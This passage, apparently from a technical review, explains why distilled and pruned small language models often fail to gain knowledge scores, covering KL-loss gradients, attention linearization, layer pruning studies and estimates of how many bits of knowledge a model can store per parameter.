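The scoring also overstates the failure, because an answer counts only if all four digits are right. Qwen3 4B scored 11%. If its errors were independent across the four digits, it got about 58% of individual digits right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In one solution that Tang and Yang print, it wrote 0135 instead of 8135.

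### Changing the loss and the source of the text

For two of the models, Tang and Yang also varied the loss and the source of the text separately. The table gives accuracy on single questions about the new tables.

| Text written by | Loss | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Reverse KL | 11.0% | 33.0% |
| Student | Forward KL | 54.1% | 94.1% |
| Teacher | Forward KL | 54.1% | 93.0% |

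Switching to forward KL made the students far better at learning facts, but who had written the text made almost no difference. For skill, student-written text raised the probability that students gave to correct solutions under either loss, perhaps because they had practised continuing from their own steps.

Results with other losses were mixed. With Qwen3 4B and student-written text, the Jensen–Shannon divergence scored only 9.1% on facts, while ToDi, which weights forward and reverse KL separately for each possible token, scored 64.3%. ToDi also did better than plain forward KL on unseen trees. Losing facts is therefore avoidable when training on the student's own text.

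Learning facts and learning skill also changed the students' weights in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity between 0.004 and 0.046 (1 would mean the same direction). In Qwen3 4B, learning facts changed the last layers most. Zhao and colleagues found that instruction training in general also changes the last layers most, so the location of a change is not enough to tell whether a model has learned facts or a style of answering.

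### Real questions from 2026

Tang and Yang also collected 809 questions about facts that became public in 2026, after the pretraining of their student, Qwen3 4B. They trained the teacher on the questions and answers until it scored 84.6%. They then trained the student on the same questions by on-policy distillation with reverse KL, and its score fell from 11.3% to 9.6%. The drop of 13 correct answers could be noise, but closing even a tenth of the gap between student and teacher would have added about 59.

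The matching result for skill is weaker than in the synthetic tests. A maths teacher that scored 43.8% on 201 competition problems raised the student's score from 17.4% to 23.9%, which is also a change of 13 answers. With so few problems, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points. Tang and Yang did not try forward KL on the real questions, so it is unknown how well it would have worked there.

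Better reasoning can still raise a knowledge score. When Calderon and colleagues let reasoning models think before answering, the models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but failed to recall directly, and 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. A student that learns reasoning from its teacher may therefore recall more of its own stored facts on a test like MMLU-Pro.

### Why reverse KL neglects a missing fact

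The effect of the loss follows from its gradient. Let $z_v$ be the student's logit for token $v$, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The gradients with respect to this logit are

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p_T\|p_S)}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v) - p_T(v)$$

for forward KL, and

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T)}{\partial z_v} = p_S(v)\left[\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)} - \mathrm{KL}(p_S\|p_T)\right]$$

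for reverse KL. A negative gradient means that training raises the logit.

Suppose the teacher gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, and both put the rest on one wrong token. Under forward KL, the gradient on the right token's logit is

$$0.001 - 0.9 \approx -0.90.$$

The reverse KL for the two distributions is about 2.29, and the logarithm of 0.001/0.9 is about −6.80, so the gradient is

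$$0.001 \times (-6.80 - 2.29) \approx -0.009.$$

Forward KL pushes the missing fact up about 100 times as hard.

Tang and Yang explain their result by saying that the student is barely penalized for leaving out a token to which it gives a negligible probability. That is true of that token's own term in the reverse KL, but the total is not small, because the student puts 0.999 on a token to which the teacher gives only 0.1. The reverse KL is 2.29, compared with 5.89 for the forward KL. The gradient still does little to correct the error, since the factor $p_S(v)$ scales down the gradient for any token that the student considers very unlikely. This is consistent with the training curves, in which the reverse-KL loss levelled off above zero in the runs with the facts teacher.

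The difference is much smaller if the student is undecided instead of confidently wrong. Suppose the student gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1, while the teacher puts 0.99 on the right one and divides the rest equally. The gradients are then −0.89 for forward KL and −0.61 for reverse KL. Tang and Yang report that their students tended to spread probability over several digits, which may be why they learned some of the table entries. In a real question, a name or date that is new to the student is one option among the whole vocabulary and may start with a tiny probability, so reverse KL would be less likely to teach it.

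The Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same weakness. In the two-token example, its gradient on the correct token is only about −0.003. The GKD round in the Tulu 3 experiment used this divergence, so it was poorly suited to teaching facts to which the student assigned almost no probability. The SFT round before it did not have this problem.

### What this means for Alpaca

Alpaca's student was trained with SFT, so its loss was already in the forward KL direction. When the teacher has written the right token and the student gives it a probability of 0.001, the gradient on its logit is 0.001 − 1, or about −1, so training pushes the student strongly towards any unfamiliar fact in the answers. If knowledge scores still don't rise, the direction of the loss is not the cause. The most likely cause is that the data don't contain the facts the test covers. Too few repetitions may also contribute,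 because models learn unknown facts slowly.

Switching to on-policy distillation on the same requests would probably not help. It could make the student better at reasoning, but the usual reverse KL loss would weaken the training signal for any new facts that came up.

### Facts hidden in the teacher's probabilities

A teacher's full probabilities can also carry facts that the training text never states. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) showed this in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* by having a teacher memorise random pairs, then training a student on the teacher's probabilities for only some of them. The pairs follow no pattern, so a student that learned only the correct answers for those pairs could only guess the rest.

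The simplest case is a teacher that sorts inputs into two classes by a weighted sum of 1,600 numbers. It can memorise random classes for up to about 3,100 inputs. Suppose it has memorised 2,016, and the student sees its exact scores for 80% of them, or 1,613. Each score gives one equation in the teacher's 1,600 unknown weights, whereas the class alone would show only whether the score was positive or negative. With 1,613 equations, the student can solve for all the weights and reproduce the teacher's answers for the other 403 inputs. In the experiment, students reached at least 99% accuracy on the unseen inputs once they had about this many scores.

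Behrens and Zdeborová then fine-tuned a GPT-2 teacher to memorise 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each sequence paired with one of 1,000 random labels. They trained students with the same architecture on the teacher's probabilities for some of the sequences.

| Share of sequences the student saw | Accuracy on the unseen ones |
|---|---|
| 20% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 80% | 65.2% |

Guessing would give 0.1%. The students had picked up many of the teacher's memorised labels without ever seeing the sequences they belonged to.

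Much of this information lies in the probabilities of unlikely answers. Behrens and Zdeborová raised these probabilities by dividing the teacher's logits by a temperature of 20, which flattens the distribution. At very low temperatures, almost all the probability goes to the top answer and the information disappears. In a smaller network, setting the lowest probabilities to zero also reduced what the student learned about unseen pairs. This could matter in practice, since developers often save space by storing only the probabilities of the teacher's few most likely tokens.

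Alpaca's text records only one token at each position, so almost none of this information could reach the student. A teacher's full probabilities on everyday requests might in principle reveal a little embryology. However, the GPT-2 teacher and students had the same architecture, and the test sequences looked just like the training ones. In ordinary distillation, the student is usually much smaller than its teacher, and an exam question on embryology looks nothing like a request for a polite email. In the PyTorch case study on Alpaca data, full probabilities added almost nothing beyond SFT.

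## Students made by pruning or altering the teacher

A student built from the teacher's own weights starts with the teacher's knowledge, minus whatever the alteration destroyed. Its MMLU score can fall because facts are gone from the weights (a loss of storage), or because the facts are still there but the altered model can no longer use them in the test (a loss of access). A little training on text without those facts might restore access, but lost facts can only be restored from a source that contains them.

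### Replacing the attention in Llama 3 8B

Zhang, Arora and colleagues (2024) altered existing models without pruning them. In *Low-Rank Linearizing of Large Language Models*, they replaced the models' attention with a kind that needs less computation, then retrained the models on a cleaned version of Alpaca. They called the method LoLCATs.

In ordinary attention, each token $n$ has a query vector $q_n$, and every token $i$ up to that point has a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The output for token $n$ is a weighted average of the values,

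$$y_n = \sum_{i \le n} \frac{\exp(q_n^\top k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le n} \exp(q_n^\top k_j/\sqrt{d})}\, v_i,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The exponential allows the model to put nearly all the weight on one earlier token. But the model has to keep every key and value in memory and compare each new token with all of them, so long texts become expensive.

Linear attention replaces the exponential with a product of learned functions, $\phi(q_n)^\top \phi(k_i)$, which gives

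$$\hat{y}_n = \frac{\phi(q_n)^\top \sum_{i \le n} \phi(k_i)\, v_i^\top}{\phi(q_n)^\top \sum_{i \le n} \phi(k_i)}.$$

The two sums no longer depend on the query, so the model can keep them as running totals of a fixed size and discard the individual tokens. But linear attention is poor at imitating attention that concentrates on a few tokens. LoLCATs therefore keeps exact attention for a window of recent tokens (64 in the main experiments) and uses linear attention for everything earlier.

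Training has two stages. In the first, attention transfer, the researchers freeze the original weights and train only the new parts. The original and new attention process the same Alpaca text, and training reduces the squared difference between their outputs. Each layer passes on the output of the original attention, so an error in one layer does not affect the training of the next. In the second stage, the researchers switch the model to the new attention and train it on the Alpaca text with the ordinary next-token loss. They use LoRA on the attention weights alone, which trains less than 0.09% of the parameters. The two stages together take about 40 million tokens, counting repeats.

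The table compares the original model with a fully converted one and one that kept the original attention in the first 16 of its 32 layers. PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | All layers converted | Half the layers converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 79.9 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
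| ARC, easier part | 80.1 | 81.7 | 80.2 |
| ARC, harder part | 53.3 | 54.9 | 53.4 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 79.7 | 79.2 |
| WinoGrande | 73.1 | 74.1 | 73.6 |
| MMLU, five-shot | 66.6 | 52.8 | 65.8 |

The fully converted model did slightly better than the original on the first five tests but lost almost 14 points on MMLU. The loss was consistent across three runs with different random seeds, which averaged 52.7 on MMLU with a standard deviation of 0.6.

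Loss of storage probably doesn't explain most of this. The conversion changed the number of parameters by only about 0.2% and left the feed-forward layers, which likely store most facts, unchanged. The attention weights may also store some knowledge, but the second stage changed them only slightly.

The half-converted model supports the same conclusion. It went through only attention transfer, on 20 million tokens, which left all its original weights unchanged. Its score was 13 points above that of the model that scored 52.8, although it had the same feed-forward weights and had been trained on no more exam material. The main difference was that half its layers could still attend precisely to the whole prompt. The two models were separate, so the higher score does not show that further training recovered lost points.

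### What the converted model could no longer do

Zhang, Arora and colleagues suspect that part of the MMLU loss occurs because the model has to look back through the prompt for the letter of the right option. The five-shot MMLU prompt is also long, because it contains five solved questions. The other tests in the table used no solved examples, and the usual test software scores them by the text of the options, so the model doesn't have to find a letter.

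Another experiment used a task that requires no stored knowledge. The researchers hid a five-digit passkey in about 8,000 tokens of filler text and asked the model to repeat it. The original Llama 3 8B almost always succeeded, as did a version that kept ordinary attention and was trained on Alpaca with LoRA. The converted model trained on Alpaca failed every time. It succeeded every time when the researchers instead used passkey examples in both training stages, so the new attention was evidently capable of the task but had not learned it from Alpaca.

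The choice of training text also affected MMLU. When Zhang, Arora and colleagues replaced Alpaca with the same amount of general web text, the score rose from 52.8 to 55.2. Selecting the passages in which the original model attended furthest back raised it to 56.5, although scores on the other tests fell. Adding about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA to Alpaca, in MMLU's five-shot format, gave 54.5. These gains are all small compared with the original loss, so the explanation based on long-range attention is plausible but incomplete. Scoring MMLU by answer text would be a good further check.

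If storage were the limit, one would expect the largest models to lose least. But the MMLU score fell by about 11 points at every size in the Llama 3.1 family, from 66.1 to 54.9 for the 8B model, from 78.8 to 67.7 for 70B and from 83.0 to 72.2 for 405B. (The two larger models trained on web text instead of Alpaca.)

The quality of the replacement attention seems to have mattered more than the amount of training text. SUPRA, an earlier conversion method, used 100 billion tokens on Mistral 7B, and the model's MMLU score fell from 62.4 to 34.2. LoLCATs used 40 million tokens and kept a score of 51.4.

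### Pruning Qwen3-32B to sort headlines

Pruning removes parameters, so facts can disappear with them. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026) measured how much general knowledge a model loses when developers shrink it for one narrow task, sorting financial headlines into 35 classes such as lawsuits, product recalls and changes of chief executive. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, labelled about 485,000 synthetic headlines and wrote out its reasoning before each label.

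The researchers removed some layers and narrowed the rest. Before any distillation, pruning the model to half its size lowered its MMLU score from 83.6 to 40.3 and its MMLU-Pro score from 65.5 to 17.2. After correction for guessing, the share of MMLU questions it could answer from knowledge fell from about 78% to 20%.

In the main experiments, Ghita and colleagues alternated pruning with distillation, training the student after each cut to match the original teacher's probabilities on headlines, reasoning and labels. The table shows one student at successive sizes, down to 16% of the teacher's. Macro F1 measures performance on the headlines, averaged over the classes. Each class's score combines the share of the model's assignments to that class that were correct with the share of the class's headlines that the model found. A score of 1 would mean full agreement with the teacher's labels.

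| Share of teacher's size | Parameters | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | Headlines (macro F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, before training | 32.8B | 83.6 | 65.5 | 1.00 |
| 79% | 25.9B | 76.5 | 54.2 | 0.77 |
| 58% | 19.0B | 62.1 | 33.9 | 0.75 |
| 37% | 12.1B | 40.9 | 14.0 | 0.62 |
| 16% | 5.2B | 26.9 | 9.0 | 0.78 |

The smallest student sorted headlines as well as one five times its size, but scored close to chance on MMLU. (The dip to 0.62 came at a stage where results varied a good deal between runs.)

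Ghita and colleagues suggest that the loss of general knowledge depends mainly on the student's final size, because the number of pruning steps made little difference to the final MMLU score. That may hold for students trained only on headlines, but a size of 5.2 billion parameters can't be a general limit, because the smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored far higher, at 56.9, after training on GPT4-Alpaca. The pruned student was large enough to hold exam knowledge, but pruning had damaged what it had, and training on headlines did little to restore it.

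### Why reasoning text helped and bare labels did not

Ghita and colleagues also compared ways of training students half the teacher's size. They trained some students on the label alone and others on both the label and the teacher's reasoning. For each kind of text, they tried LoRA with the ordinary next-token loss and full training on the teacher's probabilities with forward KL.

A label has only a few tokens, whereas the reasoning before it can run to hundreds or thousands. With equal weight on every token, the label would hardly count, and the researchers found that such training was unstable. They therefore averaged the loss over the two parts separately and combined the averages:

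$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \bar{\ell}_{\text{label}} + (1-\lambda)\, \bar{\ell}_{\text{reasoning}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.5.$$

Full training on labels alone lowered the pruned model's MMLU score below 40.3, and using more headlines lowered it further. LoRA training on labels alone left the score near 40.3. When the training data also included the reasoning, the score rose under both methods.

The researchers plot these scores as curves, but another set of runs indicates the size of the gain. A student that reached half size in two rounds of pruning and distillation, with 25,000 and then 50,000 headlines, scored 51.4. That is 11 points above the model pruned to half size without distillation, although some of the difference may come from pruning in two steps. It is 32 points below the teacher.

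Ghita and colleagues propose that training on the reasoning keeps the student's broader behaviour close to the teacher's, but they did not test this. The idea is plausible given what the loss measures. When the student trains on bare labels, the loss covers only a few tokens per headline, so any weight change that improves those predictions lowers it, even if the change ruins the model's answers to everything else. To match the teacher throughout a long piece of reasoning, the student has to write coherent text, refer back to the headline and compare it with the list of classes. Answering an exam question requires many of the same abilities.

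The LoRA results fit this account, since a small update can do less damage to the rest of the model. But the comparison is rough because the two LoRA set-ups trained different sets of weights.

Reasoning about company news contains few facts about anatomy or physics, so most of the recovered MMLU points probably came from better access to knowledge that survived pruning. The students may have relearned some facts in the runs that used the teacher's full probabilities, because those probabilities can carry facts that the text does not state.

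The same training did little harm to an unpruned model. Ghita and colleagues trained the full 32B model on 200,000 headlines, and its MMLU score stayed at about 82 with either method. An unpruned student starts as a copy of its teacher, so its probabilities should already be close to the distillation targets, leaving little to correct. A pruned student starts much further from those targets, so training has to make large changes to its weights using only headlines.

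This also shows that the narrow subject matter was not the main cause of the MMLU loss, though it did lower the unpruned model's MMLU-Pro score from 65.5 to between 57 and 59.

### Distilling a pruned model on general text

Developers who want a pruned model to stay general-purpose distil it on far more varied text. For example, *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes two Minitron models pruned from Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion parameters. One has all 32 layers, but narrower, and the other has only 16 layers at full width. Both trained on 94 billion tokens after pruning, with forward KL to the teacher's probabilities as the only loss.

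The researchers did not have Llama's original pretraining data. They found that a teacher gives poorer guidance on unfamiliar text, so they first trained the teacher on about 100 billion tokens of the new data. They used the same recipe to shrink Mistral NeMo from 12.2 to 8.4 billion parameters, distilling on 380 billion tokens. The table gives five-shot scores for the original models and the distilled students.

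| Model | Parameters | Distillation tokens | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0B | – | 65.3 | 48.6 |
| Student with narrower layers | 4.5B | 94 billion | 60.5 | 41.2 |
| Student with fewer layers | 4.5B | 94 billion | 58.7 | 16.8 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 12.2B | – | 69.0 | 56.4 |
| Student with narrower layers | 8.4B | 380 billion | 69.5 | 58.5 |

The Llama Minitron students lost about 5 and 7 points on MMLU, although pruning had removed almost half of the parameters. Both losses are smaller than that of the Qwen student that scored 26.9 after training on headlines. The comparison is not controlled, because pruning had removed 84% of the Qwen teacher's parameters. The Minitron students also trained on about 36 times as much text as the whole headline dataset contains, and their text covered many more subjects.

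The Mistral student scored half a point higher than the original model, but it did not beat the teacher that trained it, which scored 70.1 after its extra training on the new data.

These results show what a pruned model can regain, but they give little evidence about whether the facts survived pruning. The 94 billion tokens are almost 28,000 times as many as Alpaca's answers contain, and a model can learn many facts afresh from that much general text. But Sreenivas and colleagues found that a pruned model was a much better starting point than a randomly initialised one, so the remaining weights must have preserved something useful, which could include general language ability as well as facts.

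### Reasoning after pruning

The 16-layer student kept most of its teacher's MMLU score but only about a third of its GSM8K score. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) examined the same model further in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. It had no instruction training, so they first fine-tuned it on model-written answers to a set of instructions called Dolci. It then scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original Llama 3.1 8B's score, and 15.3% on MBPP+, a test of short programming tasks, about a third of the original's score.

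The model also did badly on sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which it had to answer with a single digit and no written working. Llama 3.1 8B got 58% of them right. Pruning lowered this to 13%, and the later distillation and fine-tuning did not restore it. The weakness was therefore not limited to long answers, and a multiple-choice score can fail to show such damage.

Further training aimed at reasoning could recover much of the lost reasoning ability, while changing the knowledge score very little. Sreenivas and colleagues trained the same 16-layer student on maths and code, then on general instructions, and then in two rounds on preferences between answers. Its GSM8K score, now measured without solved examples in the prompt, rose to 71.1, compared with 83.8 for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Its MMLU score was 61.2, less than 3 points higher than before.

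Training a pruned model on the subject being tested does not always fully restore its score. Shrestha and colleagues removed 8 of the 32 layers from an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which lowered its GSM8K score from 79.3 to 0.9. They then trained all the remaining weights on about 54,000 solutions that the unpruned model had written to GSM8K training problems. The score recovered to 51.5 at best. In a similar experiment, a pruned Mistral 7B reached only 11.3, compared with 46.1 for the original.

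### Knowledge that survives but does not come out

MMLU scores can recover with much less training. Shrestha and colleagues also removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the unpruned model write new answers to the Alpaca requests. After training for two passes over about 50,000 of these answers, the pruned model scored 65.7 on MMLU, about 97% of the original's score. Everyday requests can't have supplied that much exam knowledge, so nearly all of that knowledge must have survived in the remaining layers.

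The pruned model scored somewhat higher when trained on the unpruned model's answers to the Dolci instructions (66.8) than on the answers that came with the dataset (64.0). The unpruned model's answers are probably easier for the pruned model to match, since it still has most of the same weights.

Pruned models do not always recover this fully. When the researchers chose layers by the same method and then used the same kind of training on Alpaca requests, Qwen2.5 7B kept only 54% of its original MMLU score. It kept 85% when they removed the last layers instead. The effect of pruning on knowledge therefore depends on which layers are removed, as well as how many.

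In *ShortOPD*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe the missing abilities of pruned models as "demoted, not erased". They removed 4 of the 36 layers from Qwen3 4B and gave it up to 64 attempts at each GSM8K problem. The pruned model solved 49.0% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 88.1% for the unpruned model, but it solved 91.2% at least once in 64 attempts. The unpruned model would also do better with 64 attempts, so the pruned model had not kept all of its ability. But it could still produce many correct solutions that it had become unlikely to generate. They also cite a similar finding for short factual answers, where pruned models could still pick the right option but failed to write it.

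Their remedy was on-policy distillation, with the unpruned model as teacher. They removed 9 layers from Qwen3 4B and trained the pruned model on its own attempts at about 30,000 maths and programming prompts, after which it scored 54.3 on MMLU. Two reinforcement-learning methods, which reward correct answers but supply no teacher probabilities, scored 43.0 and 38.4 with the same pruned model and prompts. In the 8B version, on-policy distillation reached 68.2, while the reinforcement-learning methods reached 54.5 and 51.6.

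Maths and programming prompts contain few of the facts that MMLU tests. The distillation used the Jensen–Shannon divergence as its loss, which only weakly raises the probability of answers to which the student assigns very low probability. The higher MMLU scores are therefore better evidence that the student regained access to facts it already had than that it learned new ones. Because the researchers scored MMLU by answer letter, some of the improvement may also come from better use of the letters.

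Retraining a pruned model can restore its abilities in one area but not in another. In a separate experiment, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained the pruned 4B model on a mixture of maths, code and general requests, then repeated the training with one part left out each time, keeping the total number of prompts the same. Leaving out the maths prompts lowered the GSM8K score from 62.7 to 8.0, and leaving out the code prompts lowered the HumanEval score from 43.9 to 0.6. A dataset of everyday requests may therefore leave some abilities unrepaired even when the student still has much of what it needs for them.

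Question answering recovered least in the full-mixture experiment. A judge model rated the trained student's summaries 7.9 out of 10, close to the teacher's 8.9, but rated its answers to questions only 2.0, compared with the teacher's 4.4. Training for three times as long raised the question-answering score only to 2.2. Answering a question usually depends more on facts in the weights than summarizing does, because a summary takes its facts from the text in the prompt. Removing the nine layers may have erased some of the facts in the weights, or the training prompts may never have required them.

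## Estimates of how much knowledge a small model can store

A small student might fail to learn its teacher's facts because it lacks the capacity to store them. Whether this could explain flat scores after training on Alpaca depends on how much information the Alpaca answers contain and how much a model of the student's size can store. Researchers measure both in bits. A choice among $n$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 n$ bits, so the answer to a four-option question carries two bits.

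### Invented biographies

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people, because nobody can list every fact in a real pretraining corpus. A program gave each person a random name, gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, and put these into sentence templates. The employer was one of 263, which takes about 8 bits to record, and the birth date was one of 67,200, which takes about 16. All the details except the name come to 47.6 bits per person.

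A model also has to learn which of the 160 million possible names occur in the data. With a million people, this adds about 7.3 bits per person and brings the total to about 55 million bits.

Most models learn the details only partly, so Allen-Zhu and Li work out the stored bits from the model's loss. For $N$ people and a model with $P$ parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

$$R = \frac{N\log_2\!\left(N_0/e^{p_1}\right) + N\log_2\!\left(S_0/e^{p_2}\right)}{P},$$

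where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of details, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the average losses on a person's name and details. A model that guesses the details at random has $p_2 = \ln S_0$, which makes the second term zero. A model that always gets them right has $p_2 = 0$ and receives credit for all 47.6 bits.

Models with 1 million to 500 million parameters peaked at about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. The LLaMA and Mistral architectures did about as well as GPT-2's. At this rate, a 7B model could hold about 14 billion bits.

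The models could also use most of what they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, they could answer questions about the other half, but only when the training text had described each person in varied wording. Models trained on a single wording of each biography could recite it but answered almost no questions about it. Each Alpaca answer also has only one wording, so a student might memorise a fact from it and still fail an exam question that tests it differently.

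### How often a model has to see a fact

Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter, and the LLaMA and Mistral designs stored about 1.3 times less than GPT-2's. These figures describe how many exposures it takes to fill a model's capacity with facts. A model with spare capacity can learn a single fact after far fewer exposures. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, learned the catalogue numbers of medical terms after about 15 to 60 exposures on average.

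Mixing in other text can slow the learning considerably. Allen-Zhu and Li combined the useful biographies with seven times as much text about other people, drawn from a pool of 100 million, too many for most of them to appear in training even once. After 100 exposures to the useful facts, the model had stored about a twentieth as much of them as it did without the other text. Even after 1,000 exposures, it had stored less than a model trained for 100 exposures on useful text alone, which held about 1.3 times as much.

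But when the junk text repeatedly covered the same 1,000 people, the model learned the useful facts as well as it did without the junk. Marking the useful biographies with a special token also reduced the loss at 100 exposures from twentyfold to twofold, evidently because the model could learn which text to remember.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, tested repetition in more ordinary pretraining. They started with a corpus of educational web pages and removed passages containing any of 28,108 Wikidata facts, which left 58 billion tokens. They then inserted sentences stating each fact 10 to 10,000 times. They trained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters and tested the facts as four-option questions, scored by the text of the options.

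Recall rose with repetition up to a point and then fell, eventually below that of a model that had never seen the inserted sentences. Larger models peaked after fewer insertions, and a larger corpus moved the peak to more. Lv and colleagues describe recall after $F$ insertions by the curve

$$P(F) = aF^{b}e^{-cF},$$

which peaks at $F = b/c$. The inserted sentences came from fixed templates, so monotonous wording may have contributed to the fall. In any case, a small model can fail to recall a fact because it saw the fact too rarely or in a poor form, even if it has room for it.

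### Random sequences

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training models on random text, which contains no facts or patterns. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704 bits.

A model that assigns a sequence $x$ the probability $p(x)$ can compress it to about $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits. The saving is what the model has memorised:

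$$m(x) = 704 + \log_2 p(x).$$

A model needs all 704 bits to encode a sequence it has learned nothing about, but almost none if it can predict every token. Morris and colleagues trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on more and more sequences until the total number of bits saved levelled off, at about 3.6 per parameter. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the weights raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision did not increase how much the models stored.

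The random-sequence test counts everything the model memorises, whereas the biography test counts only names and personal details. The biography models also had to use parameters to learn how the sentences work and to connect each name to the right details in many wordings, none of which is counted. The random-sequence models also trained for longer. In the largest test in the random-sequence paper's main table, a model with 6.9 million parameters could store about 36,000 sequences, and a training run was long enough to show it a set of that size more than 50,000 times. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter, but neither paper tested them separately.

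*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a lower figure, about 0.78 bits per parameter, for another family of small transformers trained to memorise random labels. Two bits is therefore a convenient middle estimate, not a fixed value.

### Rare facts as a measure of size

Neither method works on a finished model whose training data are unknown. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) instead uses questions about facts so obscure that a model could hardly deduce or guess them. Some ask when a little-known institution was founded, and others ask for a computer scientist's research area and one paper, system or colleague connected with that person's work.

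The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. Six reference models of increasing size, starting at 0.5 billion parameters, determine the tiers. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next smaller one does not. The last tier contains questions that all six get wrong. Li removed 89 ambiguous questions before calculating the results.

Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, average accuracy over the tiers rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy ($R^2 = 0.910$). At this rate, a 70B teacher would score about 29 points higher than a 1B student. Estimating a model's size from its accuracy is much less precise, with a 90% prediction interval from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate.

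Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found that about 9% of the questions in the first version of the work were ambiguous or had wrong answers. The code also raised negative tier scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. Correcting both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model whose real size is not public, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li agreed that the method could not reliably estimate the size of closed models. The revised version no longer penalises wrong answers and estimates that GPT-5.5 has between 1.5 and 15.1 trillion parameters.

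The comparison of older and newer models has held up better. Li fitted accuracy to both size and release date for 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At equal size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33). Sturb and LawrenceC also found almost no change over time in the original data under every adjustment they tried.

Newer small models don't appear to know many more rare facts than older ones of the same size, but the interval allows a gain of up to 4 points a year. The scoring also counts a refusal as not knowing, so the trend could understate what newer models know if they refuse more often.

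On other tests, newer models have improved much faster. The table shows Li's estimates, which are based on scores that developers published for open models. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of the science test GPQA.

| Test | Models | Gain per month at equal size | Variation explained by size alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 points | 90% |
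| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 points | 71% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 points | 69% |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 points | 52% |

Among models of equal size, scores rose by about 24 points a year on GPQA Diamond and about 7 on MMLU, but barely changed on SimpleQA. Li concludes that developers have found ways to fit more reasoning ability, but not more facts, into the same number of parameters. The SimpleQA result is based on only ten models. Some of the rise on MMLU may also come from multiple-choice questions in the pretraining data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that such practice could account for most of the newer models' lead.

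MMLU scores have risen a great deal among models of about the same size. Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, scored almost twice as high on five-shot MMLU as LLaMA 7B, the original Alpaca student. LLaMA 7B therefore scored far below what a model of about its size can reach.

### Alpaca's content compared with a student's capacity

The answers in Alpaca contain about 3.4 million tokens. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a completely unpredictable token would carry about 15 bits. Even if all the answers were random strings, they would contain only

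$$3.4 \text{ million} \times 15 \approx 51 \text{ million bits}.$$

At 2 bits per parameter, this is about 0.4% of the 14 billion bits that a 7B model could hold.

Real answers are far more predictable than random text. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, notes that a model's total loss during its first pass over a dataset gives an upper limit on the bits needed to memorise it. It puts the usual loss at about 1 bit per token. By that estimate, Alpaca's answers contain about 3.4 million bits, most of which would describe wording rather than facts.

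The table shows the same comparison for a 1B student and for Gudibande and colleagues' largest training set, which has 150 million tokens.

| Training text | Bits per token | Total | Share of a 7B model's capacity | Share of a 1B model's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca answers | 15 | 51 million | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Alpaca answers | 1 | 3.4 million | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 150 million tokens | 15 | 2.25 billion | 16% | 113% |
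| 150 million tokens | 1 | 150 million | 1% | 8% |

Only the larger dataset, made of random tokens, would exceed the storage capacity of a 1B-parameter student. Alpaca is too small to fill that capacity, so limited capacity cannot by itself explain why the student's score stays flat.

The result depends little on the assumed storage rate. Even if a 7B model stored only 0.78 bits per parameter, Alpaca would take up less than 1% of its capacity in the worst case.

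Training runs with fewer adjustable parameters also suggest that models have enough room for instruction data. Thinking Machines trained Llama models on Tulu 3 with LoRA, which trains only matrices added to the model, and tried many matrix sizes. With the smallest matrices, learning slowed partway through, apparently because they had run out of room. The larger ones learned about as well as full training did, with far fewer adjustable parameters. If a fraction of the parameters was enough for Tulu 3, which has about 18 times as many examples as Alpaca, the full model had plenty of room for it.

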